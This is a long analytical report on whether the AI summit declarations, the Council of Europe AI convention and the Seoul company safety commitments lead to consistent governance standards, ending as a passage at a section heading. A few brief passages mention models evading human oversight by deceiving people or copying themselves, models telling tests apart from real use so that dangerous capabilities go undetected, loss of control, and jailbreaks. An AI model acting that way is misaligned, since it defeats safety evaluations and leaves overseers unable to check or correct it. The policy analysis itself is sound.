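# Whether international AI declarations produce consistent governance standards across sectors

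## How a declaration could become a common standard

An international declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) is a political text in which governments state shared aims and make promises about how people should build and use the technology. Signing one creates no legal duty. Governments have signed several since 2023, most visibly at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Banks, hospitals and carmakers were already using AI under the rules of banking, medicine and road transport. Whether the declarations lead to consistent standards across those fields depends on many later steps by people other than the leaders who signed them.

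Lawyers classify declarations as soft law, which consists of written norms, such as principles, codes and guidance, that no court enforces directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts soft law with hard law, meaning the statutes that legislatures pass and the regulations that governments adopt under them.

The best-known soft law on AI, the OECD's AI Principles, predates the summits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy, adopted them in 2019. The five principles cover matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and come with recommendations to governments. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, credits the OECD's work with influencing policy in more than 70 countries. But "influencing" could mean anything from a ministry borrowing a phrase for a strategy paper to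 a regulator writing a new testing duty.

### Five kinds of text

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 created no enforceable obligations between the governments that endorsed it, whereas a treaty places a duty under international law on the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use the technology. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states and is separate from the European Union.

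The convention is not yet in force, so its signatories currently owe one another little more than the signatories of a declaration do. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union made on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention would take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. If all four came in December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027. Only 15 of the 46 member states have signed in their own name, and none of those belongs to the EU. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

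A law, such as the EU AI Act, binds people and firms within a jurisdiction, usually under threat of a fine. In supervisory guidance, which is less binding, an authority explains how it reads the law and what it expects to find when it inspects. The European Commission, for instance, has published guidelines with worked examples of the practices that the AI Act prohibits. A firm may depart from guidance, but it should be ready to give a good reason.

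A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out, in checkable terms, how to build, test or manage something. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes laws, which define what is acceptable, from standards, which specify how a firm demonstrates it. Its model is European data protection law, which requires firms to keep personal data secure without telling them how to organise the work. Many firms turned to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which gave them a structure for assessing risks, controlling access and keeping records that an auditor can check.

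One AI example is the standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, which the European standards bodies published in October 2026. Wasi and colleagues point out that ISO 27001 governs how a company works, whereas an AI standard must also cover how a product behaves, and the same model can behave differently when its users or data change. A quality management standard mostly covers how a company works, which may be the easier part to standardise.

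### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act is a horizontal rule, meaning it applies to AI in every sector. A sector rule covers a single field, such as banking or medical devices, and applies to AI only when someone uses it there. AI governance is hard to compare across sectors mostly because both kinds of rule apply at once.

The Act has been taking effect in stages since 2025, and its duties are stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses,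 which include recruitment, creditworthiness checks and the pricing of life and health insurance, begin on 2 December 2027. Under the Act's classification rules, set out on the European Commission's page *Article 6*, a system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. They apply where the AI is a safety component of a product, or is the product itself, and existing law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale, as with many medical devices.

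### From a promise to a loan desk

If governments promise to make AI well tested and accountable, several groups have to act before that promise changes how a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. First, a standard-setting body, which is an international committee of regulators or experts, turns the aim into recommendations. For banks, the usual route runs from the G20 group of large economies to the Financial Stability Board. A national parliament or regulator then writes a rule, and supervisors visit the bank and ask for evidence. The promise changes daily work only at this stage, when an analyst has to test the credit model before release, record the results and check the model again when the mix of borrowers changes. Later, officials from other countries may review whether the national authorities did what they agreed to do.

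Standards reach hospitals through a similar chain that also includes the manufacturer. Device regulators agree on principles in their own international forum, national regulators write them into approval rules, and the manufacturer does most of the testing. The hospital is responsible for using the tool as approved and reporting problems.

The process can stop early if no one requests a standard, because standards bodies usually wait to be asked. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date, explains that the Commission refers developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

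A standards body given the task can miss its deadlines, as the European bodies did twice for the AI Act. It can also produce the wrong standard. Wasi and colleagues warn that large incumbents may steer a standard towards their own tools, or make compliance so expensive that smaller firms drop out.

National politics stops many governance efforts, including some that have advanced well beyond a communiqué. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued. In the United States, President Biden's executive order told the national standards agency, NIST, to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it, as Faveri and colleagues recount.

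An enacted rule still needs an authority with staff to enforce it. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributed the heavier-than-expected burden on firms partly to late standards and partly to late national arrangements for governance and assessment. Supervisors in different countries can also interpret the same sentence differently, and the regulation warns against this.

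Review by peers is the weakest step, because it comes last and rarely carries a penalty. Parties to the Council of Europe convention must report on their measures within two years of joining. A conference of the parties can then make recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention is not in force, so nobody has had to report yet.

### Three meanings of consistency

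People who call for consistent AI rules often mean different things. In the strictest sense, consistent rules are identical, imposing the same duty in the same words with the same threshold. The AI Act comes close to this within the EU because one regulation applies in every member state, although separate national authorities enforce much of it.

Rules are interoperable when they differ but the work a firm does to meet one counts towards another. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can limit a duty in the AI Act for products where EU product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, according to the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A manufacturer in such a case could do one set of tests and paperwork instead of two. Faveri and colleagues use "regulatory interoperability" for any intentional overlap between rules, including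 national policies that align with an international organisation's principles. That definition is too broad here, because two countries can align with the same principles and still make a company do everything twice.

In the least demanding sense, a common standard means only shared aims, and much of the world already has that. Wasi and colleagues compare the EU's binding risk tiers, China's algorithm filings and security reviews, the United States' voluntary risk framework and the non-binding guidance of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. They find common objectives but such incompatible ways of pursuing them that a system may count as low risk in one place and high risk in another.

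Even a treaty may not produce a common standard. The Council of Europe convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with them. Norway has declared that it will do the first, and Ukraine the second.

### Five questions, and the problem of cause

Comparing a treaty with a bank rule or a vehicle regulation requires asking the same questions about each: what the text covers, what duty it imposes and on whom, what measure or threshold determines whether someone has met that duty, who checks, and whether anyone can trace the later rule back to a declaration.

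The convention is a useful test case. It covers AI that public authorities use and lets each state choose how to address private AI. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. States must "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because of the word "maintain", a state whose existing laws suffice can join without passing a new one. The Council of Europe (2024) text ties the response to the severity and probability of harm but sets no figure for either. Each state must appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and the conference of the parties provides international oversight.

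Tracing the cause of a common standard is harder. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private firms through the AI Act. The Act contains the treaty's principles, but they did not come from the treaty. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024, three months before the convention opened for signature. Someone who compared only the two texts ten years from now might well conclude that the treaty had shaped the Act.

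Two texts can also resemble each other because both drew on a third. The convention defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD had used the same words in its revised definition of 2023, and the AI Act also uses them. Shared wording this distinctive is decent evidence that the definition spread, but not that any duty spread with it.

Lawmakers sometimes adopt similar rules independently because they face the same problem. In 2021, New York City passed a law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit in the previous year. The law passed two years before the AI summits began, so the idea of independent testing did not originate with them.

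A rule that resembles an earlier declaration may not have come from it. The link is more convincing if the rule cites the declaration, repeats an unusual phrase or number from it, or comes from a committee that the declaration assigned work to. If governments that refused to sign adopted the same rule at about the same time, the declaration probably mattered less than its supporters think.

### What declarations might be good for

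Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are the most hopeful about loose commitments. They regard the present tangle of principles, voluntary codes, safety institutes and standards bodies as the best fit for a technology that changes this fast. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and depends on many organisations that agree on protocols among themselves. Some efforts will duplicate others, and they count this as an advantage, since overlapping schemes serve as natural experiments and the failure of one does not sink the rest. (They concede that the internet also spread harmful material, and that engineers had to add security afterwards.)

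This is an argument for a network. The stronger claim, that declarations lead to soft law which later becomes binding, needs separate evidence. Wasi and colleagues offer a precedent in the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A US executive order and government purchasing rules made it a practical requirement for suppliers, without a treaty. Soft norms can therefore become requirements, but in this case the change came from the US government, a very large customer.

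Others want an institution with real authority over developers. Kerry and colleagues name UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as advocates of a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Wanting such a body implies that promises without inspection are not enough, though not that declarations are worthless. The convention suggests that binding law does not always supply what declarations lack. It is binding in form, yet two years after it opened it has one ratification, and its duties are nearly as open-ended as a declaration's. Commitments seem to need precise duties and someone with the power to check them, and a treaty can lack both.

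Turobov and colleagues would begin with particular fields and leave agreement on broad principles for later. They analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, dating from 2016 to March 2024, using ChatGPT to help sort the themes. They concluded that the four organisations' approaches complement each other more than they conflict, and that the best prospects for cooperation are in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare, where the benefits are clear and the security concerns smaller. The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests, because international organisations tend to write in compatible language whatever their member states then do. If the sector-by-sector view is right, medical device rules in different countries should resemble one another whether or not their governments signed the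 same declarations. Banking would be an even better test, because its regulators already have international committees and long experience of checking models, but finance is not among the five fields.

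## What states promised at the four AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have met at four AI summits so far: at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one text. Seoul produced two main ones, a declaration that the leaders of a small group of governments signed on the first day and a more detailed statement that ministers from a larger group signed on the second. None of the texts is binding, so the strength of a promise depends largely on the verb. A government that "plans" to do something by a certain date has promised more than one that "takes note" of it.

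| Text | Endorsers | Typical verbs | Testing | Standards | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | affirm, recognise, resolve | Mainly a job for developers; governments to work on metrics and tools | Only "common principles and codes of conduct" | None |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | recognise, support, intend | Shared evaluations and data sets, "where appropriate" | Intention to promote international standards | None |
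| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | recognise, plan, intend | Outside evaluations; joint testing guidelines | None | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | affirm, underline, note | None | "Policy standards", unexplained | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | recognise, take note | A voluntary platform with benchmarks | None | None |

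### Bletchley and the right to differ

The Bletchley summit focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signatories including China and the United States accepted that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and each decides for itself when action is appropriate.

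The governments set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" means that each country writes its own policies. In the same sentence they recognised that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The EU, which was still negotiating the AI Act, could sign this without changing its plans, and so could a country that planned no AI law.

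The signatories made the developers of powerful systems mainly responsible for testing, saying they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Governments would work on "appropriate evaluation metrics" and testing tools, but the declaration does not explain what makes a metric appropriate or use the word "standard".

A smaller group, which did not include China, went a little further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, reports that leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The same eleven governments signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, so the states keenest on joint testing had largely formed a group by the end of the first summit.

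### Seoul and interoperability

At Bletchley, governments had agreed to tolerate each other's different rules, but at Seoul the eleven leaders wanted those rules to fit together. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three Seoul texts. In the main one, the leaders recognised "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks". Interoperability suits diplomats because a developer who had tested a model for dangerous chemical knowledge in London, for example, would not have to repeat all the tests for Tokyo, and neither government would have to rewrite its rules. However, the leaders did not define the term or name any two frameworks that should fit together.

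The signatories were more concrete in the Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex on safety science. They intended to make their technical methods more compatible, to exchange evaluations or create them jointly, and to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". No other declaration in the series contains such an intention. It comes closest to promising common standards, but the fewest governments supported it.

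The ministers' statement the following day had wider support. Compared with Bletchley, its list adds Mexico and New Zealand but omits Brazil, China and Ireland. Ministers saw a growing role for themselves in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They planned to write safety testing guidelines together through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The statement also left room for national discretion. Each government would set up its own framework for managing risk, "in our respective jurisdictions", and testing methods would have to allow for different cultures and languages.

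### What became of the thresholds

The most exact promise of the series is in the ministers' statement and concerns thresholds, the points at which a model's risk would be severe without added safeguards. Ministers said a model might reach a threshold if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, with "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the French summit.

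A threshold gives an inspector something to check. If a rule requires only that developers test for biological risk, each developer can choose its own test and decide what counts as a bad result. If two regulators instead agree that a model needs extra safeguards once novices using it can complete a certain share of a hazardous laboratory procedure, they can run the same trial and compare results. Even a rough threshold from the ministers might have given standards bodies a starting point.

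The French summit came less than nine months later. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) published the Paris statement with its list of signatories. The statement contains no threshold, no proposal for one and no account of what happened to the work. The signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" launched at Bletchley and Seoul. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had made the plan, 21 signed. A year later, 25 of the 27 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the words "threshold", "risk" or "safety".

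In February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Vaishnaw listed dangerous-capability thresholds among the report's practical approaches and called global risk management frameworks "still immature". The declaration that India published as summit host that month addresses neither point.

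The first edition of that report had the same due date as the threshold proposals. In their Seoul statement, ministers looked forward to seeing it before the Paris summit, and it appeared in January 2025. The report had a chair, a team of writers and a secretariat, whereas ministers named broad groups to work with on the thresholds but gave no one the job of producing a draft. I would not attribute the different outcomes entirely to this, since governments and their priorities had also changed, and officials may have continued the work out of public view. Companies largely took over setting the thresholds, under the safety pledges they had made at Seoul.

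### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

France had changed both the title and the scale of the event. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, recounts that Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 participants from over 100. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment. The statement itself is about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Its signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They also affirmed that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", which is the Paris version of Bletchley's proviso. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which dates from November 2026, is a separate text.)

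The American government gave no official reason for staying out, the Law Gazette noted, so the explanation comes from press reports and Vice President JD Vance's speech. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, according to *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). CSIS adds that Washington reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

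RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had set three conditions beforehand: no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement meets only the first of these reported conditions. It does not mention existential risk, but it has a passage on AI and the environment and several references to the UN.

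Britain objected for almost the opposite reason. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) explained that the government agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, however, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

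### Why almost everyone could endorse New Delhi

A year later the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, the figure *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) gave on 24 February.

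The declaration contains little that a government would want to refuse. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The endorsers "take note" of something six times, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook on infrastructure, which commits them to little more than acknowledging it. They promise to work on a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The closest provision to a testing requirement is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform of tools and benchmarks that countries can adapt to their own contexts. If each country adapts a benchmark, the results may no longer be comparable across countries.

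The absence of binding rules seems to have been enough for the United States to endorse the India summit's declaration. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and warned them against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. Many people would describe the declaration that the United States then endorsed as purely symbolic. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the endorsement as a sign that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's wording also helped. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, pointed out that the passage on "industry-led voluntary measures" matches the administration's own position. The declaration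 also omits the UN and gender equality, both of which the Paris statement mentioned, and treats the environment mostly as a matter of energy efficiency.

China had already signed at Bletchley and Paris before it endorsed the New Delhi text. It did not sign the Seoul leaders' declaration, which includes a promise to protect "democratic values" that the New Delhi text lacks. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because it had refused the Paris text for being vague on governance and weak on security. The New Delhi text is vaguer on governance, and on security its endorsers mainly observe that understanding the subject "remains important". Perhaps Britain had lowered its expectations. A wish to stay close to the United States would also fit both decisions, but that is a guess.

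### Did governments trade content for support?

Texts with more signatories appear to have made weaker promises. Eleven governments agreed to promote international standards, 28 agreed to work on thresholds, and 91 governments and organisations agreed to take note of a playbook. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, said that delegates in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

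But the bargain explains only part of what happened. Ministers at Seoul promised more than governments had at Bletchley and kept nearly the same number of signatories, though China did not sign. The Paris statement had less safety content, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it, and neither did Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye, all of which had taken part at Bletchley. The number of countries invited also matters, because a summit for 100 countries will collect more signatures than a summit for 30, whatever the text contains.

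Most of the Seoul signatories did not need a weaker text to keep them on board. They had accepted the threshold plan in 2024, and 21 of them signed a statement without it in 2025. The safety provisions may have disappeared because the hosts, France and India, wanted to discuss investment, access and adoption instead. The drafting history of the New Delhi text weakly supports this explanation. The draft that the Council of the European Union sent to national delegations on 10 February (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026) is almost word for word the final version, so nobody weakened it at the summit itself. However, that draft was already labelled "revised", and earlier versions may have been stronger.

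The bargain does explain how the United States, China and Russia came to be on the same list. No text that sets thresholds or requires testing has won the support of all three. In the RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge drew the opposite lesson from Paris. He proposed a narrower process, limited to the security risks of the most advanced models, arguing that Washington would find it less threatening than rules for the whole economy.

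Military AI has separate declarations, and a cautious text has not brought wide support there. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 text, including those of the United States and China, and more than 60 in 2024, when China did not endorse. In February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain. The outcome document contains no commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, yet neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The list of endorsing states in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The United States had its own Political Declaration on military AI, with ten measures and 54 endorsing states by March 2024, according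 to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, that process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, and in October of that year the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported.

### What the summits did produce

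The clearest result of the civilian series is the *International AI Safety Report*. Leaders at Bletchley asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contribute. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in and make no policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

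The 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues list on the panel for the 2026 edition are the Bletchley countries, including China, plus Mexico and New Zealand but without the United States. The American absence is awkward for a report about frontier models because many of their developers are American, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the draft.

The report offers shared evidence to anyone trying to write a common standard, though some of it is discouraging. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release. Even if countries adopted identical tests, they could all get the same wrong result. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on frontier risks. This makes it less useful to a regulator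 worried about unfair lending or patient records.

The summits also led to a network of safety institutes. Companies made pledges on safety frameworks at Seoul, and on usage data and testing in more languages at New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### What a bank or hospital regulator would find

Governments at Bletchley listed housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice as areas where AI was already in use and posed risks. The list omits finance, which the summit texts mention as an industry only once, in the Seoul ministers' statement. The ministers wanted more AI in finance, manufacturing and logistics, and welcomed AI in healthcare as a way to improve public services. Attention turned to work and energy in Paris, and to spreading successful uses "across sectors" in New Delhi. No declaration gives a task to a banking supervisor,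 a medical device regulator or a vehicle authority.

The declarations therefore cover AI in almost every field, but their more specific passages concern frontier models. They give governments the duties of cooperating, sharing research and writing their own policies, but only encourage developers. They contain no measure of success, since the thresholds were never set, and no summit text includes a review of what governments did about the previous one. The safety report has documented origins at Bletchley, but it is a scientific review and binds no one. A sector regulator would struggle to find a sentence in any summit declaration to cite as the source of a new duty.

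In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios rejected global governance but also argued that "use-case and sector-specific regulation best allows adoption". If the American government prefers to regulate AI through the existing rules for banks, devices and cars, agreement between countries may depend more on the international committees in those fields than on the next summit.

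## The Seoul company commitments and the frontier AI laws that followed

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it would assess severe risks from its models and what it would do if a model reached a set level of danger. By the end of 2025, the EU's code for general-purpose models and statutes in California and New York included provisions for such plans. On the face of it, this is the best candidate for a summit promise that became law.

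### What the companies promised

The text contains eight numbered commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. The companies agreed to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate";
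2. set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close a model is to them;
3. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot bring the risk back down;
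5. keep improving their ability to do all this, taking account of best practice and international standards;
6. assign people and resources inside the company to the work;
7. publish how they are carrying it out, unless that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information;
8. explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks and the company's adherence to its framework.

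Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, but governments had set no thresholds by the Paris summit, so the companies had no international figure to follow. A company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company publicly explains why.

### Who signed and who published

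Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Two American companies, Magic and NVIDIA, and two Chinese ones, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

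Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. METR's index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

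The deadline probably helped. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, there were twelve (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). The count was still twelve in December, so companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure afterwards.

A company's published framework may omit what the company promised at Seoul. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So about a year and a half after Seoul, fewer than a third of the signatories had put all three in writing.

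Anthropic has since left that group. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems (one developer's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on). METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy since then. Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments is arguable. Anthropic publicly gave a reason, as the text requires when an approach evolves. But a promise not to develop a dangerous model is hard to describe as part of an "approach", because the whole scheme depends on it.

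Frameworks can still change what a company does. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. It therefore applied stronger protections against model theft and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

The companies' thresholds are similar, but two of them could get the same result from the same experiment on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's first weapons threshold applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold involves people with much the same background but covers only biological and chemical threats,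 and OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline and tests whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the twelve documents commit the companies to. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what safeguards it applies and who is in charge.

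Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because companies in a young industry are measured against industries with decades of practice. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion. Much of what any one framework lacks is therefore already in another company's framework.

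Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. A tolerance should state both the probability and the severity of a harm, for example a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a hundred people, but the frameworks tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, where a model escapes human direction, companies mostly describe research they intend to do, and few describe safeguards they could use now.

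Companies could improve more in governance than in any other area by copying one another. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, though both practices are routine in banks.

The frameworks are also vaguely worded. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several judge their own risk relative to what competitors have released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others may follow without breaking any promise. An outsider reading such a framework cannot easily predict what the company would do in a crisis or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better understood as tools for a company's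 own learning than for holding it to account. They scored the contents of the documents and did not observe the companies' conduct, so a careful company with sparse documentation would score badly.

### The earlier promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. Fifteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores.

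Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security and good reasons not to disclose it. A company got a zero whenever the researchers found too little public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish.

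The 53% and the 18% are not comparable because Wang and colleagues scored companies against their own promises, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the promises against an outside ideal. A company could do well on the first measure and badly on the second by promising little and keeping its promises. Both groups attribute the problems to loosely worded pledges that nobody was responsible for checking. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit the company's role in making AI, and include public reports.

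Part of the Seoul text also comes from the White House pledges. Its introduction lists current best practices, which are the eight White House commitments in the same order. They start with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and end with using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. An American agreement with mostly American companies therefore supplied a good deal of an international document ten months later.

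### How frameworks entered the law

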